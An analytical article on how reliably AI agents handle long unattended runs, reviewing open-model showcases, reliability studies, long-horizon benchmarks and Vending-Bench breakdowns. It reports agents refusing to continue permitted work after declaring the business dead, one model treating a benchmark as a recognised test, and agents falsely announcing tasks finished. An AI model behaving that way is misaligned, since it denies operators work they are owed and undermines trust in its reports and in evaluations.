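The longest single-project run by an open model in the table is the chip design in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. In 48 hours, the agent used open-source tools to design a chip of under 4 square millimetres, which met its timing target of 100 MHz and generated more than 8,700 tokens a second in simulation. Simulation can test the design without anyone making the chip, but it leaves out whatever might go wrong in manufacturing. According to the research notes *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face, the model wrote two of the code repositories released with it, which are labelled as demonstrations, not products. Outsiders can therefore inspect the result, but they can't tell from it how many attempts came before.

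Z.ai's *GLM-5.1* documentation claims that the model can work continuously on a single task for up to eight hours. In a database test, the agent had unlimited attempts to make searches faster without losing accuracy. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* reports that it reached 21,500 searches a second after more than 600 rounds and substantially changed its approach six times, including around rounds 90 and 240. The previous best, 3,547 searches a second by Claude Opus 4.6, came from a standard 50-round test, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better. But the result suggests that GLM-5.1 could keep finding improvements long after round 50.

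Z.ai promises "more stable long-task execution" in its documentation for the successor, *GLM-5.2*, but doesn't give a longest run in hours. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise describes the company's newest long project by the amount of work rather than the hours. An agent improved a simulated human over 167 missions and 420 reviews, until the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds instead of collapsing almost at once.

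### Why many of these runs could survive their own errors

Most of the jobs in the table are single projects, so they aren't a direct test of the argument from separable tasks. But speeding up code resembles a stream of separate items because the agent can measure the speed after each change and undo the change if the code got slower, so a bad attempt wastes only the time spent on it.

An agent trying to improve a measured score is more likely to succeed the longer it runs, provided that the measurement is sound and the agent keeps the best version. If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a real improvement, the chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Debugging a complex system, or writing a long document whose parts must agree, usually provides no such score.

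Z.ai acknowledges that GLM-5.1 still has trouble assessing its own work reliably on tasks without clear metrics, recognising dead ends sooner and staying coherent over thousands of tool calls, The Decoder reports. For the desktop project, which had no score to maximise, Z.ai put the model in a loop where it reviewed its own output after each round and chose what to add. The company says the result had a working file browser, terminal and games, but a list of features is a less precise test than searches per second.

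Moonshot's five-day monitoring agent comes closest to the work this view is about. It handled alerts for the company's own engineering team, from detection to resolution, and Moonshot published an anonymised log of its work. Moonshot's description does not include the counts an operator would most want: how many incidents occurred, how many the agent missed and how often it made one worse.

Alibaba gives more figures for a similar job, although again with the closed Qwen3.7-Max. The company had the model search its own training records for cheating. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* reports that the model examined 13,952 records over 86 hours and flagged 1,618 cases. Each record is a separate item, so this counts as a narrow, persistent task. But the agent wrote 13 new detection rules as it went, and a bad rule could have affected every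 later record. Alibaba calls the flags accurate but doesn't say how many cases the agent missed.

### A best run and a success rate

A developer's showcase establishes that a model can do something at least once. Operators who plan to leave an agent unattended need to know how often it succeeds, and they can't learn that from one chosen run.

Suppose an agent completes a 12-hour project in 5% of its attempts. A developer who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to publish, and one who tries 50 times has a 92% chance. Publishing the best run in a product announcement isn't necessarily dishonest, but without the number of attempts, readers can't tell a 5% success rate from a 95% one. Even if the developer tried only once, the success would be weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a 5% success rate succeeds on its first attempt one time in 20.

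Moonshot AI reports that on Claw Eval, a test of agent tasks, Kimi K2.6 succeeded at least once in three tries on 80.9% of the tasks, but in all three tries on only 62.3%. Someone who needed the agent to succeed three nights in a row would therefore get that result on about three in five tasks. These are ordinary test tasks, and nothing suggests that the gap is smaller for projects that take 12 hours.

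GLM-5.1 did poorly on an outside test, SWE-Marathon, which consists of very long programming projects such as building a compiler. The company Abundant AI ran the test, and the model card *GLM-5.2-FP8* reports the scores. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai advertised as working alone for eight hours, scored 1.0, compared with 13.0 for GLM-5.2 and 26.0 for Claude Opus 4.8, the best closed model listed. These projects differ from Z.ai's demonstrations, so the scores don't refute those demonstrations, but they do show that a successful eight-hour run is weak evidence of how a model will do on its next long project.

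A user who was independently benchmarking GLM-5.1 wrote in Hacker News' *GLM-5.1* discussion that its single-attempt answers were more impressive than its work as an agent. The user suspected that the model got worse as its context filled up, but was still collecting samples.

Agents do better on narrower jobs. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* includes a test with 50 separate problems, each to speed up code for graphics chips within 500 tool calls. Kimi K2.6 produced faster code in 80% of cases, GLM-5.1 in 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, in 54%. These results call for caution because Alibaba competes with the developers of all three models. The rates are also well below the 98% in the invoice example. But a failure does little harm here, because the operator can keep the old code, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five may be worth running overnight.

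Alibaba also gave the three open models the task from its 35-hour run. GLM-5.1 made the code 7.3 times faster, Kimi K2.6 5.0 times and DeepSeek V4 Pro 3.3 times, compared with 10 times for Qwen3.7-Max. Some of the models Alibaba compared stopped early, after five rounds in a row without a tool call. They had in effect stalled, but this did no harm because their earlier improvements remained in place.

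Another advantage of separate tasks over long projects is that an operator can measure the success rate directly. If the agent processes 1,000 invoices overnight and a person checks 149 at random without finding an error, the operator can be 95% confident that the agent got at least about 98% of the batch right. One person could do that check in a day. To establish the same rate for 12-hour projects, the agent would have to complete 149 of them without a failure, which would take about 75 days of continuous running on one machine.

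## How fast success falls with task length in tests of open models

If errors compound on every kind of work, success should always fall steeply with task length, but if narrow jobs mostly escape compounding, it should fall on some kinds of work and hold steady on others. Khanal, Tao and Zhou tested this in *Beyond pass@1*, the reliability study mentioned earlier, on ten open models with tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. Other researchers have since given newer open models much larger jobs and let them work for hours at a time.

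### Ten open models on 396 tasks

The study has 396 tasks, 99 in each of four length classes. Each class is split evenly among software engineering, web research and document processing. The shortest software tasks include fixing a bug in a single function, and the longest include moving a program from Python 2 to Python 3. In document processing, a short task might be to convert one table to another format, and a long one might be to merge five linked technical specifications and resolve the contradictions between them.

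The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. The results below come from the simpler harness, a loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result.

The main measure is pass@1, the chance that a single run completes the whole task. Repeated success, written pass^k, is the chance that all of k runs complete it. Repeated success would equal p^k only if every task had the same pass@1 of p, and real tasks differ too much for that. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in one attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If its chance had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only 2% in all eight, so GPT-4o must have been nearly certain to complete some tasks and likely to fail others.

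Partial credit measures how much of a task an agent completes, even when the run fails. Each task has three to six weighted subtasks. In one task, the agent has to speed up code that queries a database far too often. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that completes only the first two subtasks gets 0.60, but pass@1 counts the run as a failure.

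The table shows pass@1, in per cent, by the time each task would take a person.

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 79.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 73.7 | 52.5 | 62.6 | 55.6 |
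| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 59.6 | 44.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 53.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 8.1 |

The mean success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. Three models still passed about 80% of the longest tasks, while the two smallest passed fewer than 10%. The figures have a margin of error of up to ten points because each seems to be based on one outcome per task for 99 tasks.

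Scores on short tasks were a poor guide to scores on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks, but its score was 28 points lower on the longest. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B had almost the same score on the shortest tasks but were 20 points apart on the longest.

### How steep the decline is

The strong models' success rates fell much more slowly with task length than they would under a constant hazard rate per minute of human work. DeepSeek V3 passed 92.9% of the tasks that take a person five minutes or less. The longest tasks take at least 24 times as long, so at a constant hazard rate it would have passed at most 0.929^24 of them, or about 17%, but it passed 79.8%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the average success rate fall more slowly, but the gap also suggests that human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do.

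Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than compounding alone would predict. They assume that a task in the 30–120 minute class has about four times as many steps as one in the shortest class. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of tasks in the shortest class, so compounding predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, in the 30–120 minute class. Its actual rate was 22.2%.

Among the other models, only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse than the same calculation predicts. Mistral Small did far better, scoring 62.6% against a predicted 29.5%. Several of the weaker models lost more than expected between the first class and the second, but their losses then slowed or stopped. The mean rose slightly between the two longest classes, from 50.5% to 52.1%, whereas compounding would have lowered it further.

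The evidence from early failures is also ambiguous. On the shortest tasks, 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before the agent completed a subtask, compared with 25% on the longest. The researchers take this as a sign that one error leads to others. But an agent that fails on the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so the longer tasks may have been harder from the start.

### Software and documents

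The decline depended strongly on the field. This table gives the average partial-credit score across all ten models.

| Field | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Success on document tasks probably stayed nearly flat as the tasks got longer because even the long ones took an agent few steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 89% of six-step tasks and 67% of twenty-step tasks. The two fields could therefore differ this much even if the agent were equally reliable at each step in both, so the flat line may not mean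 that narrow jobs can be left running for longer.

The document results are compatible with compounding, and they don't test a stream of work, because each run ended after one assignment. They do show that a job can take a person hours without being any riskier for an agent than a five-minute job.

Much of the fall in success on software tasks came from the weaker models. On the two longer classes combined, the four strongest models passed 78% of software tasks on average, and the other six passed 20%. Kimi K2.5 did almost as well on software (82.3%) as on documents (83.8%). Llama 3.3 70B passed only 12.1% of the software tasks, while Mistral Small, a third of its size, passed 69.7%. An operator can't infer the risk of failure from the field alone, or from the size of the model.

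### Why strong models vary more on long tasks

Khanal and colleagues also measured how much results varied from task to task, comparing the two longer classes of task with the two shorter ones. For the four strongest models, the variance was 2.4 to 2.6 times as high on the longer tasks. Among the other six, it rose by at most 26%, and it fell for the weakest.

The changes in variance mostly follow from the average pass rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and close to zero when success or failure is nearly certain. Kimi K2.5 passed 94.4% of the shorter tasks and 81.8% of the longer ones, so its variance should rise from 0.053 to 0.149. Llama 3.1 8B passed 18.2% and 4.9%, so its variance should fall from 0.149 to 0.047. These predicted changes are close to the measured ones.

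The researchers call a large increase a sign of capability and recommend models that combine it with high success on long tasks. But a model that passed 95% of tasks at every length would show no increase and would be a better choice than any of the ten. The increase still matters to an operator because it means a strong model that almost never fails on short jobs is harder to predict on long ones, even though it still completes most of them.

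### Long tasks, short runs

The harness stopped each run after 50 or 70 steps (the paper gives both figures) or 120,000 tokens of input. The sorting night from the first section would take 1,600 steps and 1.2 million tokens. "Very long" in this study therefore refers to the work a person would have to do, and the results can't show how an agent performs after running continuously for hours.

A cap of 50 to 70 steps is low even for ordinary work by current models. On a leaderboard of coding tasks from the Kotlin programming language project (Kotlin, 2026), Kimi K3 averaged 63 steps and about 17 minutes per task, and completed 66.7% of the tasks.

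The harness also aborted a run when the agent repeated the same call three times within six steps. This saves money in an experiment, but it turns a stall that could have lasted all night into a quick failure. The researchers switched off thinking in the Qwen3 models, which may have made their decline steeper.

### Up to three hours in a terminal

Success rates are lower in tests with much longer runs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks, with a limit of 90 minutes for most runs. The agents typed commands in a terminal to read files, edit code and run programs. Tasks included reproducing a published experiment and repairing a broken program for analysing climate data. An average run took 239 steps and used 9.8 million tokens, about 80 times the token cap in Khanal's study.

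A run counted as a success if it earned at least 0.95 of the available partial credit. Grok 4.5, a closed model, did best, with 13 successes. Among the open models, Kimi K2.7 Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on three tasks each, GLM-5.1 on two and GLM-5.2 on one. Kimi K2.6, whose 12-hour and 13-hour projects Moonshot advertises, succeeded on none, although it scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on five.

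Of the 660 unsuccessful runs that Li and colleagues classified, 79% ended because time ran out while the agent was still working, so these low rates don't show that the agents broke down. The researchers also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on candidate tasks and adjusted the tasks until they were challenging. The model's low score is partly a result of that adjustment, so it can't show how quickly success falls with task length in ordinary work.

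*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test to 77 tasks, extended the time limit to three hours and scored the work every 30 minutes. This makes it more informative than the first version because it shows what happened during each run. Kimi K3 succeeded on 22.1% of the tasks, Tencent's open model hy4 on 19.5% and GLM-5.3 on 15.6%. The best closed model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 48.1%. Several of the researchers work at Tencent, so hy4's result deserves some extra caution. The test predates Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo.

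Scores on shorter terminal tasks don't predict these results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Kimi K3 scored 88.3% and GLM-5.3 scored 88.2%, according to Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3*. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% on the same test. The three models were within one point of each other on these short tasks but as much as 32 points apart on the long ones. However, the long tasks are a different and deliberately difficult set, so length doesn't account for the whole drop.

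The agents mostly kept making progress during the three hours, with the average partial-credit score rising from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. Of the successes, 42% came after the first hour and 21% after the second. Open models depended heavily on the extra time. The median successful run took 121 minutes for hy4 and 141 minutes for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Every model had a higher average score after three hours than after one, even on the original tasks that the models never finished. Only 65 of more than 1,100 runs ended more than 0.05 below an earlier score, mostly in games and puzzles where a bad move can destroy previous work. These results suggest that long runs don't generally collapse, at least over three hours.

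The harness helped the agents, though, by checking their work whenever they announced that they had finished and making them continue if it failed. Of these announcements, 92% came in runs that never passed. GLM-5.3, hy4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each made between 3 and 14 of them on average on tasks they did not solve. Without a reliable check, an unattended run could have ended at the first false announcement, with perhaps an hour or two of useful time left.

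Clock time also affected the rankings. The model hy4 averaged 141 seconds per step, so it completed fewer than 80 steps in three hours. Its typical success took only 58 steps, and it might well have succeeded more often on faster hardware.

The fields rank differently here than in Khanal's results, where software did worst on the longest tasks. Systems and security work had the highest average score, at 0.73, and Kimi K3 led that category with 0.84. Scientific computing averaged 0.30. Of the 24 tasks that no model solved, 12 involved auditing and repairing a faulty analysis. In such tasks, the agent has to keep looking for hidden defects after fixing the visible errors, and it has no signal for when to stop. How easily an agent can check its own work may matter more than the field.

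### Projects that would take a person weeks

The tasks are even larger in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark on which GLM-5.1 scored 1.0 and GLM-5.2 scored 13.0. Its 20 projects include building a C compiler and rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another language. The researchers estimate that each project would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents had 2 to 10 hours, depending on the project, and didn't know the limit. They got no credit for partial success.

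The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness, five times on each project, for 1,300 runs in total. Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 were among the models. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

Open models have improved quickly since then. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 42.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19.4, according to *GLM-5.3*. The two models were released about two months apart, so the success rate on projects of this length more than doubled in that time. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that both use the same base model and that Z.ai attributes the gains to post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

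Scores from different tables are risky to compare. GLM-5.2's score rose from 13.0 to 19.4 between versions of the benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26.0 in Z.ai's earlier table but 40.0 in one from Moonshot AI. Moonshot's table is useful for testing compounding because it gives the same six models' scores on a short benchmark and a long one.

In *Your Benchmark Measures a Sprint. Your Agent Runs a Marathon*, Floyd attributes much of the gap between short and long results to compounding. If this is the main explanation, short scores should predict long ones. GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 13% on SWE-Marathon, as if each marathon project were a chain of about 10.7 short tasks that all had to succeed (0.827^10.7 ≈ 0.13). The last column uses the same chain length to predict the other models' SWE-Marathon scores.

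| Model | Weights | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Marathon | Predicted from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 82.7 | 13 | 13 (by construction) |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 83.4 | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 84.6 | 40 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 88.0 | 35 | 25 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 88.3 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 88.8 | 39 | 28 |

The chain predicts GPT-5.5's score exactly and shows how a gain of a few points on short tasks could double the score on long ones. But it underestimates the other four models' scores by 10 to 23 points. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are about one point apart on the short tasks and 26 apart on the long ones, so long projects must depend on something the short tasks barely measure. Floyd suggests that this includes recovering from errors, checking the work and managing context.

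Task length alone doesn't determine how well a model does. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 scored 74.4% on FrontierSWE, whose projects take from hours to dozens of hours. FrontierSWE has different projects and its own scoring rules, but a model with a fixed maximum running time would be unlikely to do so well on one set of long projects and so badly on another.

Longer runs did not succeed more often on SWE-Marathon. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each project by how many tokens they used. The fifth that used the fewest succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3%. In one harness, none of the 71 runs in which the agent's history had to be summarised succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Summaries may lose important details, but runs that need them are also likely to be already going badly.

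The researchers then looked for the causes of 746 failures. In 141 of them (19%), the harness or the environment crashed before the agent took a step. The researchers set aside another 79 for lack of evidence and attributed the remaining 526 to the agents. Of those, 42% were due to code that didn't work and 31% to running out of time.

### Making the same task longer

All these comparisons are between short tasks and different, longer ones, so they can't fully separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate them by lengthening the same tasks step by step. It tested only closed models, from the GPT-5 and Claude families, so its results bear on how agents in general fail as tasks get longer, not on how well open models do.

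The HORIZON benchmark measures a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight, so it counts as a short task even if an agent repeats one failed click 50 times.

The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts extra steps that the agent can't skip, such as a permission check before each change to a file. Breadth extension combines several separate tasks into one instruction. They collected more than 3,100 runs in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics.

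Performance fell as tasks got longer, but the length at which agents failed depended on the kind of work. Robotic agents could fail abruptly after a few steps. For example, an agent might reliably move one cube but fail completely when the task required three moves in sequence. Web agents handled a similar number of steps well. As tasks got longer, bad plans and forgotten information caused a larger share of failures.

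This supports the view that length itself causes failures, but not the view that success falls at the same rate in every job. Some of the differences between fields may also come from the extension method, since breadth extension suits web and robotics tasks, and depth extension suits operating systems and databases.

Breadth extension is especially relevant to narrow, persistent work because it starts with separate tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues write the minimum length of s combined tasks as

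H(s) = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₛ + ε(s)

where H₁ to Hₛ are the lengths of the individual tasks and ε(s) is the extra work of coordinating them. A robot that has stacked some cubes may need to check that it didn't knock over a cylinder it placed earlier. Likewise, an agent that receives 400 documents in one session has to remember which ones it has filed and avoid confusing one with another. A fresh session for each document removes most of that extra work, so whether the sorting night is one long task or 400 short ones depends partly on how the operator sets it up.

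## How long runs break down

If agents get worse gradually, operators can find out how long a run stays good enough and have the harness start a new one before that point. If agents instead work well until they suddenly fail, no run length is safe, and a scheduled check only limits how long a broken run continues.

Success rates don't show whether agents decline gradually or stop suddenly, and averages over time can mislead too. Suppose five agents each sell 20 drinks a day and then stop for good, on days 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180. Their average sales fall in five steps from 20 a day to zero. With more runs, the steps would blend into a smooth decline, even though no agent slowed down before stopping. Telling the two patterns apart requires a record of each run over time.

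### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) contains such records for a job made of simple tasks. An agent has to run a vending machine at a profit, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day.

The agent searches the web for wholesalers, emails them to ask what they sell, and orders by sending quantities, a delivery address and an account number. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later. A second agent, standing in for an on-site worker, fills the machine, sets prices and collects cash on the first agent's instructions. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using facts about real companies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the variety of goods, the weekday, the season and the weather. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

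A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens and take 5 to 10 hours of real time. The model's input includes only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and look them up. The score is the agent's final net worth, which counts unsold stock at the wholesale price.

Backlund and Petersson ran nine closed models, all now long superseded, five times each. For comparison, one person who didn't know the task played for five hours. The table shows results for that person and five of the models.

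| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Fewest units sold in a run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 | 80% |
| Person (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 65 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 | 13% |

Of the two best models, o3-mini increased its net worth in four runs out of five and Sonnet in three. Sonnet's average was more than twice the person's result, but Sonnet sold nothing in one run.

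One of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs reached a high net worth, while the other four failed within a few days without making a sale. This looks more like sudden derailment than gradual decline, because an agent that was declining gradually would have sold something first.

There were also signs of a slower decline. All the main models made far fewer tool calls a day after about day 120, and o3-mini spent long periods doing little except waiting for the next morning. Part of the drop in tool calls comes from averaging, since fewer runs were still going by then. But o3-mini's idle periods were real, and its net worth fell during them because it kept paying the daily fee without making any sales.

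### What set the agents off

Most of the failures began with the same mistake. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine and got an error because the storeroom was empty. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

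In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent searched for an emergency contact, wrote to executives who didn't exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. When the harness automatically reminded it to carry on, it replied that the business was dead and that no mission could continue. It sent similar replies for hundreds of messages, with $476 still in its account.

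Other models failed differently after similar mistakes. Haiku wrote every day to a supplier whose goods had in fact arrived, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. By the definitions used here, that run ended in a stall rather than a meltdown, because each message was sensible but had no effect.

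Agents rarely recovered, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did after declaring at message 245 that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it was writing a story about itself in which the character checked its inbox and noticed the date on a delivery email. The agent then had the machine filled and made some sales.

These records suggest that longer runs fail more often partly because the agent has more chances to meet a situation it tends to misread. If each delivery had a 5% chance of setting off a collapse (an illustrative figure, not a measured one), an agent would have a 64% chance of collapsing within 20 deliveries, even if it handled the twentieth as well as the first. The risk of collapse can therefore add up over a run even if the agent's performance doesn't decline, and fixing a single misunderstanding could make runs much longer.

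### Whether the agents ran out of memory

Backlund and Petersson conclude that long inputs alone can't explain the breakdowns. The model loses its oldest text once the 30,000-token window is full, so they compared the day each model's window filled with the day its sales stopped. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. Sonnet's window filled on day 51 on average, but its sales lasted until day 102. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, before its window filled on day 32.

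The correlation is weak support for this because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even that wouldn't prove the opposite, because a model that uses few messages a day takes longer to fill its window and also has more days to sell before its 2,000 messages run out. The two dates could therefore move together without one causing the other.

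The individual dates are better evidence. Haiku's typical breakdown came before its context window filled, so a full window can't have caused it. Sonnet's came 51 days after its window filled, which rules out an immediate collapse. The full window may still have contributed, because an agent may not need a lost fact until weeks later. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger windows.

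### Open models over a simulated year

Andon Labs, the company where Backlund and Petersson developed the original test, describes a second version on its *Vending-Bench 2* page. This version includes open models. A run now covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs.

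In September 2026, two open models from Z.ai were in the top ten. GLM-5.2 came sixth with $8,314 ± $1,084, and its successor, GLM-5.3, came seventh with $8,164 ± $787. The closed model GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515 ± $1,074. In June, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) had ranked GLM-5.2 first among open models.

The spread of a model's final balances is more useful than its rank for judging the risk of a meltdown. If one of GLM-5.2's five runs had ended with nothing, the standard deviation of the five balances would be at least $4,157 and the standard error of their average at least $1,859. The published spread is well below both, so no run ended with nothing, whether that figure is a standard deviation or a standard error. The same arithmetic puts GLM-5.2's worst run above about $3,400 and GLM-5.3's above about $4,600. None of these ten runs can have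 ended below the $500 starting balance, as the worst Sonnet and Haiku runs did.

Five runs are too few to rule out occasional early breakdowns. If one run in ten derailed early, a model would still have a 59% chance of completing five runs without an early derailment. A late breakdown can also be hard to see in the final balance, because an agent that made steady money until July and then stopped would still have several thousand dollars in December. However, Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. It is hard to say how much of the improvement since 2025 comes from the models, because the harness changed too.

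A poor balance is just as ambiguous, because an agent can trade badly without breaking down. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. Its agent didn't break down, but it worked out that it was in a test and treated a supplier's collapse as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly, and its orders were too small to get wholesale prices. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and that other tests have begun to measure intermediate progress and trace gains and losses to particular actions.

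Agents that stay coherent for a year can still fall far short of running the business well. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. GLM-5.2 made 13% of that amount, and GPT-6 Astra made 25%.

### Detecting a meltdown from tool calls

Reading thousands of messages to find the moment when a run went wrong is slow. *Beyond pass@1*, the study of ten open models in 23,392 runs, proposes an automatic measure called the Meltdown Onset Point. It looks only at which tools an agent has used in its last five calls, and uses entropy to measure how mixed they are:

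H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. H ranges from zero, when all five calls went to the same tool, to 2.32 bits, when each went to a different tool.

The onset point is the first call at which H is above a threshold and has risen by more than a set amount from its value five calls earlier. The researchers meant the second condition to separate a sudden loss of order from ordinary exploration, in which an agent may use many tools for a long time. They calibrated the threshold at 1.711 bits and the required rise at zero, so any increase is enough.

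Take an agent repairing a program. In its first five calls it reads four files and writes a fix. Four calls to one tool and one to another give an entropy of 0.72 bits. In the next five it rereads a file, writes a second fix, runs the tests, runs them again and searches the web for the error message. Two calls went to one tool and one each to three others, so

H = −(2/5) log₂(2/5) − 3 × (1/5) log₂(1/5) ≈ 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92 bits

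That value is above both 1.711 and 0.72, so the measure records a meltdown at the tenth call, even though the agent did what a competent programmer might do.

Five calls can produce only seven values of H, which makes the rule easy to restate.

| How five calls divide among tools | Entropy in bits | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | No |
| 4 + 1 | 0.72 | No |
| 3 + 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3 + 1 + 1 | 1.37 | No |
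| 2 + 2 + 1 | 1.52 | No |
| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 2.32 | Yes |

In effect, the measure records a meltdown the first time an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls, if its previous five calls were less varied. The harness offered seven tools, including ones for reading files, writing files, listing folders, running commands and searching the web. An agent that never uses more than three of them can't trigger the measure, however confused it is.

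### Why the strongest models had the highest rates

The table gives the percentage of runs in which *Beyond pass@1* detected a meltdown. The columns show how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
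| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models had rates of zero, except for Mistral Nemo's 1% on one class of task. The two models with the highest rates were among the three that did best on the longest tasks, which the researchers call a paradox. They argue that strong models try bold plans with many steps, which usually work but sometimes spiral out of control. Weak models, in their account, follow shallow routines that fail to finish the job but don't cause a jump in entropy.

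Part of that explanation conflicts with the measure. The researchers give the example of a spiral in which an agent repeatedly calls the same tool with slightly different inputs. But the formula counts only which tool the agent used, not the inputs. Five searches for different phrases have an entropy of zero, so this kind of spiral would lower H.

A more mundane explanation is that strong models use more of their tools. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3's detected meltdowns typically began at call 17 and MiniMax M2.5's at call 24. A long software task takes about that many calls even when nothing goes wrong, so this could simply be when an agent that is working normally moves from reading to editing, testing and looking things up. Kimi K2.5 doesn't fit either explanation well, since it was about as successful as the other two on the longest tasks but had a meltdown rate of only 4%.

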